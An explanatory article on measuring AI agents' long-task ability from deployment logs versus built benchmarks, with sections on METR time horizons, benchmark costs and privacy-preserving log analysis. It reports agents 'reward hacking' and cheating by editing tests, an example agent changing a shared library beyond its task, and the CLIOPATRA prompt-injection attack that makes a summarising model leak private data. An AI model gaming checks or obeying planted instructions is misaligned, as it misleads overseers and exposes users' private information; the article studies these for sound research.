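# Real-world deployment data as evidence of what AI agents can do on long tasks

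## What is deployment data, and what question is it meant to answer?

Deployment data is the record of an AI system's real use: what people asked for, what the system did, how long it worked and when a person intervened. Test results, by contrast, come from tasks that researchers designed to measure a system. Interest in deployment data has grown with AI agents, which are systems that use tools in a loop to pursue a goal, for example by running code or editing files. Agents now take on work that would take a skilled person hours or days, and tests of that length are expensive to build and soon become too easy. The companies that sell agents have records of millions of real tasks. The question is whether those records can show how long and how difficult a task an agent can complete.

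### One coding session

Suppose a developer runs a web shop whose invoices sometimes show the wrong tax, and asks a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code to fix the fault. The agent searches the code for tax rules, reads four files, runs the existing tests and after six minutes stops to ask whether it should correct old invoices too. The developer is at lunch and answers 25 minutes later. After nine minutes of editing, the agent is changing a library that other teams depend on. The developer notices, stops it and spends a minute typing a correction. The agent undoes the change, finishes the repair in four minutes and reports that all tests pass.

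Each search, edit or test run is a tool call, a single action by the agent. A turn is the agent's work from one human message until the agent stops or someone interrupts it. The example has three turns, lasting six, nine and four minutes. The whole 45 minutes is a session, one continuous piece of work between a user and an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, measures how long turns last, which the company can do only for its own product. When other firms build agents on its models, Anthropic receives separate requests that it cannot reliably join into sessions, so it studies those agents one tool call at a time.

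The log of the invoice session contains every message, command and timestamp. It doesn't show whether the tax is now correct, which matters most to the developer, or how long the repair would have taken a person.

### Built tasks and the time horizon

Researchers can get both facts when they build the task themselves, because they can prepare the environment, grade the result and time people doing it. The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful attempts' times becomes the task's human time, meaning the time a skilled person needs without AI.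 Where no reliable timing exists, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. An agent then attempts every task six times independently, and reviewers check suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which the agent obtained the score without doing the work.

METR next fits a logistic curve to the results, which in plain notation is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · ln t)))

Here t is the human time of a task, p(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds, and a and b are fitted separately for each model. A larger b means the probability of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) equals one half. At that point a − b · ln t is zero, so the horizon is e^(a/b).

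For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks has odds of success of 4 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 4 at 16 hours. With t in hours, that gives a = ln 4 and b = 1, and the formula simplifies to p(t) = 4 / (4 + t). The success rate on this curve is 67% at two hours, 50% at four and 33% at eight. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore four hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour.

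Real curves can be much flatter. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A model's chance of success on a single task can also be far from 50%, even when the task is as long as its 50% horizon. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved roughly a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

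The formula also assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Human times are also uncertain, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty in the calculation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, so the trend is much more reliable than the figure for any one model.

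### How far the tasks still reach

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, did not take the number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The suite has few very long tasks, and the figures for how long those take people are more often guesses. On May 8, 2026, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives it as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55, and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Alongside the result, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its suite.

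Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that testers need tasks a model fails in order to put an upper bound on its ability, and the best models had begun to solve some of METR's hardest tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the suite lacks hard enough tasks only for measuring at a 50% success rate, and has plenty of room left at 80%. He has a point, since Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours, well within the range of the tasks. But the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. In a note on the limits of the method, METR points out that a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom independently, so better results on very hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

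In November 2026 METR extended the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tasks include some that are estimated to take humans far longer and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did less well on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task. For the strongest models of late 2026, Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours,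 who derived it from a general capability index rather than from timed tasks.

### Three durations that are easy to confuse

A horizon of 16 hours refers to human time, not to the agent's running time, which is how long the agent works. METR notes that an agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. A third duration is how long a user lets the agent run unattended. In the invoice session, the human time might be three hours, the running time was 19 minutes, and the longest unattended stretch was at most nine minutes. That stretch was shorter if the developer had to approve each command, which is Claude Code's default.

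These durations can move in opposite directions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at 75 minutes. A very long run also need not imply a long horizon. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in late 2025 Anthropic said Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours and build an entire chat application. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's new model that autumn, was 1 hour 53 minutes. Both figures can be true because the first is the running time of one impressive project, while the second is the time a human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, estimated across a whole suite.

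In ordinary use around the start of 2026, the median Claude Code turn ran unattended for about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than roughly 42 minutes. Anthropic cites METR's figure of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 alongside these numbers but warns against comparing them directly. A faster model shortens turns and a more ambitious request lengthens them, so turns of the same length can reflect quite different abilities.

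### Logs, indices and field trials

Deployment data comes in three main forms. The most detailed is usage logs, which directly record which tools an agent called, when it stopped, and when a user approved or interrupted its work. Anthropic's Claude Code logs contain whole sessions, but they cover a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software. Its records of other firms' agents span thousands of customers but contain only isolated actions. A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Logs don't directly record whether a task was hard or ended well, so analysts usually use a language model, called a model judge, to classify or grade transcripts.

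Economic usage indices, such as the Anthropic Economic Index, classify large samples of AI use by type of work and periodically publish each type's share. They measure the make-up of demand, meaning which occupations' tasks people bring to an AI system, and where. Some also derive time horizons from usage, but these depend on estimates of both how long the tasks would take a human and whether the AI succeeded.

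In a field trial, researchers recruit developers who bring tasks from their own code, and randomly choose the tasks on which AI is allowed. They compare how long the work takes with and without AI to measure uplift, the change in a person's productivity caused by access to AI. Logs and indices don't contain this comparison. But the trial measures a person working with an agent, and uplift can't simply be calculated from a time horizon. METR explains that converting between the two would require knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand.

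### From use to capability

Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions; use is what people actually get it to do. Deployment data records use, and the claim of interest is about capability. For success rates the relation between them is roughly this:

observed success rate = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of what users delegate) × (the chance of success with this model, this user and this software)

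METR chooses the tasks and the software itself and leaves the user out. In real use, the tasks, software and user all vary together. Suppose two people use the agent with the four-hour horizon from the earlier example. One delegates only 15-minute jobs and sees it succeed 94% of the time, while the other delegates eight-hour jobs and sees it succeed 33% of the time. The model is the same, and the whole difference is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the observed tasks are not a random sample of the tasks of interest.

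The user also affects the outcome after handing over the task. In the invoice session, the developer caught a mistake the agent might have missed, but the log would still record one successful session. The software around the model matters too. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, when the test setup let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% when the setup discarded it, Business Standard reports. Anthropic describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

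This makes a gap between results in tests and in use hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that agents inside the company succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A model with a 16-hour horizon on tasks built for testing ought to do much better. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Some overstatement is likely, since METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a code base. But Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figures for requests that may have been ambiguous or impossible, and for faults in the agents' tools. Such failures lower the logged success rate but aren't evidence of how long a task the model could have managed.

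## How much cheaper is it to sample real use than to build test tasks?

Researchers use deployment data despite these complications largely because long test tasks cost so much to build. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR describes both constructing tasks and baselining them (timing people on them) as "super expensive". Baselining is the easiest cost to estimate, but tasks also take a lot of work to prepare before anyone can attempt them.

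### Building one long task

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers from Toptal, a network of freelance specialists, built a set of 100 coding tasks in 2026. Each task's author first submits a draft with the exact version of a code repository, a request worded as if to a colleague, and a grading plan. Building starts only after a reviewer approves the draft. The author then writes a reference solution to prove that the task is possible. The median request has 148 words, and the median solution changes 471 lines of code.

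The author then builds the environment by packaging the repository with its tools and dependencies so that it runs offline. The author also hides later versions of the code that an agent could copy an answer from, and puts the solution and the grader in a directory that the agent cannot read.

The graders need the most checking. They have a median of ten weighted criteria, and the build fails unless the reference solution scores 100% and an unchanged repository scores zero. For nearly half the tasks, the engineers wrote extra solutions that the grader had to classify correctly, including valid alternatives, lazy attempts and cheats such as editing the tests. A senior engineer reviewed every task. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, and 22 of them have no task in the final set.

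Skimping on these checks is risky. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set drawn from public repositories, and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Upkeep also costs money. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 old tasks and revised 53 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). These tasks generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat.

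### The price of a human baseline

The Toptal tasks rank models against one another, which can be done without knowing how long each task takes a person. Estimating a time horizon requires that data, and only a small set of benchmarks report it directly, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original study, used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. One of the study's authors later put the cost of baselining at over $150,000, in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. That figure excludes rewards for people who contributed tasks and the infrastructure for timing attempts. It works out at about $59 an hour, which is consistent with the minimum of $50 that Lee gives for METR's pay.

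Much of that money paid for attempts that METR could not use. In HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts. On the longer tasks, the success rate was often below half. Kwa and colleagues dropped the failures because many had causes that don't apply to an agent, such as boredom or missing expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks and move to ones where they expected to earn more.

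The table below illustrates what 100 tasks might cost at each of three lengths. It assumes a wage of $50 an hour, three attempts at each task, and failed attempts that take as long as successful ones. The success rates are invented, but they fall as tasks get longer, in line with METR's experience.

| Human time per task | Paid hours for three attempts at each | Cost | Assumed success rate | Tasks nobody completes | Cost if each task needs three successes on average |
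|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 300 | $15,000 | 80% | about 1 | $18,750 |
| 8 hours | 2,400 | $120,000 | 50% | about 13 | $240,000 |
| 40 hours | 12,000 | $600,000 | 30% | about 34 | $2,000,000 |

The eight-hour row alone requires nearly as many hours of work as METR's whole original study, and the 40-hour row requires about six years of full-time work. The estimated number of tasks that nobody completes is probably too low, because the calculation treats all tasks of a given length as equally hard, while real failures cluster on the hardest ones. A higher wage would raise every cost in proportion, and people who can do a week of specialised work may charge more than $50 an hour. They may also be unavailable. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, because many would have to quit their jobs.

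One way to reduce the cost of test tasks is to give everyone the same fixed time. In RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks that METR uses, each person has eight hours to get the best score they can, and the average score becomes the pass mark. Every attempt produces a usable result, but the method only works where partial progress earns a meaningful score. It is more common to save money by estimating how long tasks take people instead of timing them. METR's January 2026 suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. In the previous version, it had timed people on 6 of 14.

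Estimates of how long a task takes people can be poor. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a contributed task that nobody ever completed under METR's conditions. METR therefore relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the reported hours were higher. METR's data lists the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Rerunning the analysis without estimated tasks hardly changed the trend, possibly because the models of early 2025 failed most of those tasks. Models now solve some of the longest tasks in the suite, so that result is less reassuring than it was.

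### What remains to be paid for with logs

In real use, the user writes the task, supplies the environment and pays for the agent's computing. The computing alone is a substantial cost. OpenAI puts its median researcher's agent use in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices. As METR points out, the transcripts are a by-product of this work for anyone who later studies the logs.

The variety of real use is an even bigger advantage than its lower price. On the Toptal tasks, Vrdoljak and colleagues found that uncertainty from the choice of tasks was two to ten times as large as uncertainty from rerunning the agents. More runs on the same tasks therefore help little, and halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many tasks. High reliability is even harder to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task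 lengths. Under the table's assumptions, baselines for a single eight-hour band would cost $360,000, while users may give a popular agent 300 eight-hour tasks in a day.

The company still needs systems to store and sample the logs, and staff to review how it handles private material. Public figures for these costs are scarce, but they are mostly fixed, so the cost per session is small for a company with millions of sessions. Model judges are also cheap. If a transcript has 200,000 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge) and the judge costs $3 per million tokens, reading one session costs 60 cents and reading 10,000 costs $6,000.

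But people have to check the judge. In its own transcript study, METR had 34 human estimates to check the judge against. If a judge agreed with 80% of 34 human verdicts on success or failure, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 246 verdicts.

Reviewers take longer to reach those verdicts on longer tasks, because there are more changes to follow and more ways for them to interact. If reviewing takes a tenth of a task's human time, 246 verdicts at $50 an hour cost about $1,200 for one-hour tasks, $9,800 for eight-hour tasks and $49,000 for 40-hour tasks. On these assumptions, reviewing costs 8% of the three-attempt baseline in every row of the table, which makes it about 12 times cheaper at every task length. The ratio depends heavily on the reviewer. If reviewing takes half the human time, it is only about 2.4 times cheaper. Someone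 who doesn't know the code could conceivably take that long. Kwa and colleagues describe a repair that took a maintainer 5 minutes and an outside contractor 81. Each band of task lengths also needs its own verdicts, because a judge that is accurate on one-hour sessions may not be accurate on week-long ones.

When measuring the 99% horizon, even a small rate of labeling errors can cancel the benefit of a huge sample. METR notes that the label error rate must be far below 1%. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time and the judge mislabels 5% of successes and 5% of failures, the measured success rate will be about 94%, no matter how many sessions the company collects.

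Even perfect verdicts wouldn't show how long the work would take a person without AI. A judge can estimate that time, and people can compare the estimate with their own, as they did for METR's 34 sessions. But checking either estimate requires someone to do the work without AI, which brings back the cost of a human baseline.

### Both kinds of evidence arrive late

METR released its enlarged suite on January 29, 2026. All 73 added tasks came from HCAST, which METR had been assembling since at least April 2024. The added tasks improved the measurements. METR reports that the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the suite as "nearly saturated", meaning the best models solve almost all of its tasks.

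When test tasks are near saturation, small decisions have large effects on time horizon estimates. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single statistical mistake lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affects older models less.

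METR's next update with much longer tasks, by Kinniment and colleagues, came out on November 20, 295 days after the January suite. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 131 days for horizons since 2023, and at that pace they grow almost fivefold in 295 days. Anyone planning a suite can estimate how long its tasks must be:

required length = current horizon × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the best model has a 12-hour horizon and the suite takes nine months to build. By release, the horizon will be about 50 hours. To stay useful for another year, the suite needs tasks of around 345 hours, or two months of full-time work. One baseline for one such task would cost about $17,000.

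Building test tasks can go faster. Half of the Toptal tasks start from code dated September 4, 2026 or later, and Vrdoljak and colleagues had finished testing seven models on them by October 10. The Toptal engineers could work this fast partly because they did not have to collect human baselines. They chose tasks that were difficult for current models, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%. On DeepSWE, another set of original coding tasks from 2026, four models were within 0.9 points of one another by early October.

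Usage reports are also delayed. New data arrives every day, but companies have to choose a sample, classify it, review it and write it up. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 used data from November 13 to 20, 2025, just before the company released Claude Opus 4.5, so it contained nothing about the model that many readers were using by the time it appeared. METR, which already had its tasks, had published a time horizon for Opus 4.5 on December 19. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

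Shorter delays are possible. OpenAI published figures for October 2026 in November, and METR's study of its staff's January transcripts came out on February 17. Both organisations studied their own employees, which makes permission and context easier to obtain than with customers. Long sampling periods can also mix results from different models. Anthropic's study of some 400,000 Claude Code sessions ran from October 2025 to April 2026, and the company released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during that time, so an average over the whole period doesn't describe any single model.

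Deployment data thus removes the cost of writing tasks, preparing environments and running agents. It removes the cost of baselines only for researchers who accept estimated human times. Grading becomes a recurring expense because it happens after the work instead of being set up beforehand. The author of a built task defines success once and can reuse the same grader for every later model. METR's original suite produced horizons for 33 models, so baselining cost roughly $4,500 per model. A human verdict on a logged session applies only to that session. When a new model fails in unfamiliar ways, the company needs fresh verdicts to check whether its judge still detects failure.

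## How can private conversations be analysed without anyone reading them?

Logged sessions contain source code, customer records and sometimes passwords, so a company can't simply hand them to reviewers. Several companies instead have language models read the sessions, and release only counts and short descriptions of large groups of sessions. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-documented system. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. The company has let three outside research groups design studies with it, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

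### One session through Clio

In the invoice repair described earlier, an agent corrected a web shop's tax calculation over three turns. The log could also contain the names of the shop and of a customer who complained.

An analyst first draws a random sample, which Tamkin and colleagues did in two ways. One was to sample whole conversations, which gives each the same chance of selection. The other was to sample single model outputs and keep the conversations they came from. This favours long conversations, because one with 30 outputs is about 30 times as likely to be included as one with a single output. The choice of method therefore affects estimates of how common long sessions are.

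Clio then extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. Ordinary code counts the messages. A small model, originally Claude 3 Haiku, answers open questions, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions are to leave out names, locations and all other proper nouns. For the invoice session, it might write that the user asked for help correcting tax calculations in an online shop. This step should remove the names of the shop and the customer.

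Another model converts the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means uses these numbers to sort the summaries into k clusters. It assigns each summary to the nearest of k centre points, moves each centre to the average of the summaries assigned to it, and repeats this until the clusters stop changing. Anthropic keeps k secret because publishing it would reveal how much coordinated abuse could go unnoticed.

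Clio then gives a larger model 50 summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside, so that it can tell what sets the cluster apart. The model writes a name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description, again without private details. The invoice session might fall under "Fix billing and tax errors in online shops". Clio deletes clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model scores the remaining descriptions for privacy from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.

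Finally, a model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It processes about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time, proposes broader categories, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to the category that fits best. The analyst might find the invoice cluster under "Debug business software", and that category under "Develop and maintain software". The display shows the number of conversations and any other attributes the analyst requested. It doesn't show that the developer had to stop the agent unless the analyst included a question about interruptions.

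Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each. At the same prices, a run on 100,000 agent sessions of 200,000 tokens each would cost about $5,000.

### How far to trust the labels

To test the whole pipeline on conversations with known topics, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 broad categories such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered these without access to the categories, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. On 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The team thinks Claude's reluctance to write such material lowered the quality of the test data, and some of the categories overlapped.

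Staff also read 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main errors came from long conversations with several topics, where the summary left out some requests. This is a serious weakness for studying agents, because a session of several hours often contains more than one task. Clio also puts each conversation in only one cluster.

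The 94% figure is for topics and doesn't apply to questions about an agent's performance. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing the original accuracy figures for judgments of model behaviour, which the 2024 tests did not cover. It also warns that if an analyst asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find one even where everything went well. A question such as "What did the agent get wrong?" would therefore produce reports of failures in sessions that had none.

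Labelling mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can compare a label with its conversation. Anthropic had its outside partners try their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Cluster sizes are also unstable, since two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open clusters for adding detail about what each category contains.

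### Minimum sizes and the loss of rare, long tasks

In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) included a table cell, such as one task in one country, only if it covered at least 15 conversations from at least 5 accounts. It described a cluster of similar requests only if the cluster contained at least 500 conversations from at least 250 accounts. The sample was one million Claude.ai conversations, so a cluster had to make up at least one in 2,000 of them to be described.

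Suppose eight shipping companies use an agent to rewrite their port-scheduling software, a job that would take an engineer several weeks. Forty employees run 2,000 sessions in a week. These sessions may be the best evidence available of what the agent can do on long tasks, but they would not meet the minimums for a cluster. If Anthropic sampled one session in ten, about 200 would enter the sample, which is too few. Even if it analysed all 2,000, they would come from only 40 accounts, and a cluster needs 250.

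These sessions can still be included in a count. If the analyst has a model estimate how long each session's work would take a human, a cell for "more than 40 hours" can be reported once it contains at least 15 conversations from at least 5 accounts, whatever their subjects. Readers could then learn that such sessions exist and how common they are, but not what the work was or why it was difficult. If Anthropic sampled one session in 200, only about ten of the shipping sessions would remain, so the cell would reach 15 conversations only if the sample also included other long tasks.

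In the 2026 studies with outside researchers, Anthropic merged some clusters that were too small to release instead of suppressing them. The port-scheduling work might then appear among thousands of routine updates under a label such as "Modernise older business software". A typical session in that cluster would be short, and the description would not show that it included exceptional ones.

A missing cluster is therefore not evidence that agents can't do the work. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding rare ones. The loss of rare uses mainly affects the public evidence, because Anthropic can see more than it publishes. In safety investigations, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the audit, links results to accounts, and lets a few authorised employees read flagged conversations.

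### Fixed categories and samples of users

OpenAI used a different method to study Codex, its coding agent. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), automated classifiers assigned labels from a prepared list, and no researcher read the messages. One classifier labelled each request as software development, other work or personal use. Each user then received the most common label among their requests over 30 days.

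The study bases its growth figures by type of user on a 3% sample of users. Sampling users keeps each person's activity together, unlike sampling separate conversations. The team could therefore count users who run three or more agents at once, and users who submit at least one request that a model estimates would take a person more than eight hours. Ten people with unrelated week-long projects would all be included in the second count, whereas Clio might place them in ten different clusters.

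A sample of users can also miss rare cases. If only 20 people give an agent month-long projects, a 3% sample has a 54% chance of including none of them. With 200 such people, the chance falls to 0.2%, but the sample would contain only about six of them. The main advantage of clustering is that it can discover kinds of work nobody wrote a label for, which the classifiers can't do.

Johnston and colleagues checked the user labels against the job titles of a small sample of OpenAI employees. More than 90% of engineers were labelled as developers, and more than 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers. OpenAI knows its employees' job titles, so it could do this without reading anyone's messages. The result is encouraging for those two groups, but distinguishing engineers from sales staff is much easier than estimating how long a task would take.

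### Attempts to extract private data

Clio's protection depends on models following their instructions. In Anthropic's test on 5,000 conversations, the auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. That test measured ordinary leaks and did not cover deliberate attempts to cause one, which *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studied.

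The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. The planted text also contains instructions that lead the summarising model to repeat the target's private details in the published description, which the attacker can then read.

The team ran its own copy of Clio on 1,000 public conversations and added invented medical ones. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease. An informed guess without Clio's output was right 22% of the time. In the most successful set-up, which used Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker named a disease for 65% of targets and was almost always right. With Claude models, the attacker named one for 17% of targets and was always right. With 100,000 conversations, the share of targets for whom the attacker named a disease using Claude models fell to 2%, although the attacker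 now knew five symptoms.

The auditor passed all 163 descriptions from which the attack had recovered a disease, and gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. It treated age, gender and symptoms as harmless because each is common, although together they can identify someone. Anthropic found no private information in the final descriptions, but it relied on the same kind of auditor, so this finding is weaker evidence than it first appears.

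Coding sessions are vulnerable too. In a smaller test, the attack recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 invented programming requests. These requests told the assistant to keep the key exactly as written, which probably made the leak more likely.

The researchers reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. They say the company acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and described measures it was exploring, including better filters and restricted access. In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of an outside audit, in which specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from clusters the company was about to release. They identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

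The accompanying threat model, which doesn't mention CLIOPATRA, describes planted conversations as possible but far too difficult for the reward. Anthropic reveals the sampling period only after a study, so the attacker wouldn't know when to act or which question the researchers had chosen. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't test this kind of attack. They argue that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already send AI companies huge numbers of automated conversations.

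Anthropic has the stronger argument about attacks on a chosen person in a large study. If the sample includes one conversation in 100, the target's conversation has a 99% chance of being left out, and an attacker who wants 500 planted conversations in the sample must send about 50,000. But this protection depends on the large amount of data and the secret schedule, so a small study with a known design would have much less of it. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which would make people harder to identify but also hide more of the rare, long tasks.

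### What differential privacy would guarantee

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can influence what an analysis publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a system from Google, apply it to chatbot conversations. Let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an additional conversation. A randomised analysis M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

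Pr[M(x) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the invoice session is in the data. Reading everything the analysis published could raise that estimate to at most 73%. This limit doesn't depend on what else the observer knows or how well a language model behaves.

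Urania begins like Clio, with summaries and embeddings, but adds random noise when it calculates the cluster centres. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of around 200. For the invoice session, these might be "tax", "invoices" and "debugging". Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones. Another model writes the cluster's description from these keywords alone, so instructions planted in a conversation can't reach it.

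The ε of the whole system is the sum of the ε values for the centres, the sizes and the keywords. If the keyword step has an ε of 1, the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of about 7, because one conversation can change five counts. That much noise won't remove a keyword that appears 500 times, but it can easily remove one that appears six times.

Differential privacy can't recover the rare successes that Clio suppresses. If an agent completes a single 200-hour project, a differentially private report must look almost the same as it would without that project. This follows from the definition of differential privacy, so a more accurate model or a better clustering method wouldn't change it.

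The guarantee covers only what the company publishes, so employees may still have access to the logs. In Urania, it applies to each conversation rather than each person, so for someone with ten sessions in the data, the combined limit is ten times ε. With an ε of 1, the probability of a result could change by a factor of up to about 22,000. A regular user of a coding agent may have hundreds of sessions.

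Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania whose keyword list contained the diseases. At an ε of 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At an ε of 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Both values of ε are so large that the formal privacy guarantee is almost meaningless, so the lower accuracy at 25 came from the noise hindering this particular attack.

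Accounts differ on how the noise affects the quality of the results. Google has used Urania on requests to its image generator, and *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that evaluators preferred Urania's descriptions to those of a system without formal privacy. Annamalai and colleagues point to a substantial loss of quality, for example in the number of topics covered. Both can be true, since individual descriptions can read well even when the full set misses some topics.

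Estimating a time horizon requires knowing both how long each task was and whether the agent succeeded at it. According to *SHIP* (2026), which compares several private methods, earlier work mostly releases each attribute separately. If half of all sessions are long and half succeed, the agent may have completed every long task or none of them. A private system can publish a table that combines the two attributes, but that table has more cells with fewer sessions in each, so the noise matters more.

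### Agent runs that arrive in pieces

All these methods depend on the company having whole sessions to analyse. Anthropic has whole sessions from Claude.ai and Claude Code, but only separate requests from agents that other firms build on its models. These requests come through an API, an interface between programs, and Anthropic says no metadata links them to earlier ones. Each API record in the January 2026 Economic Index is a single prompt and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange.

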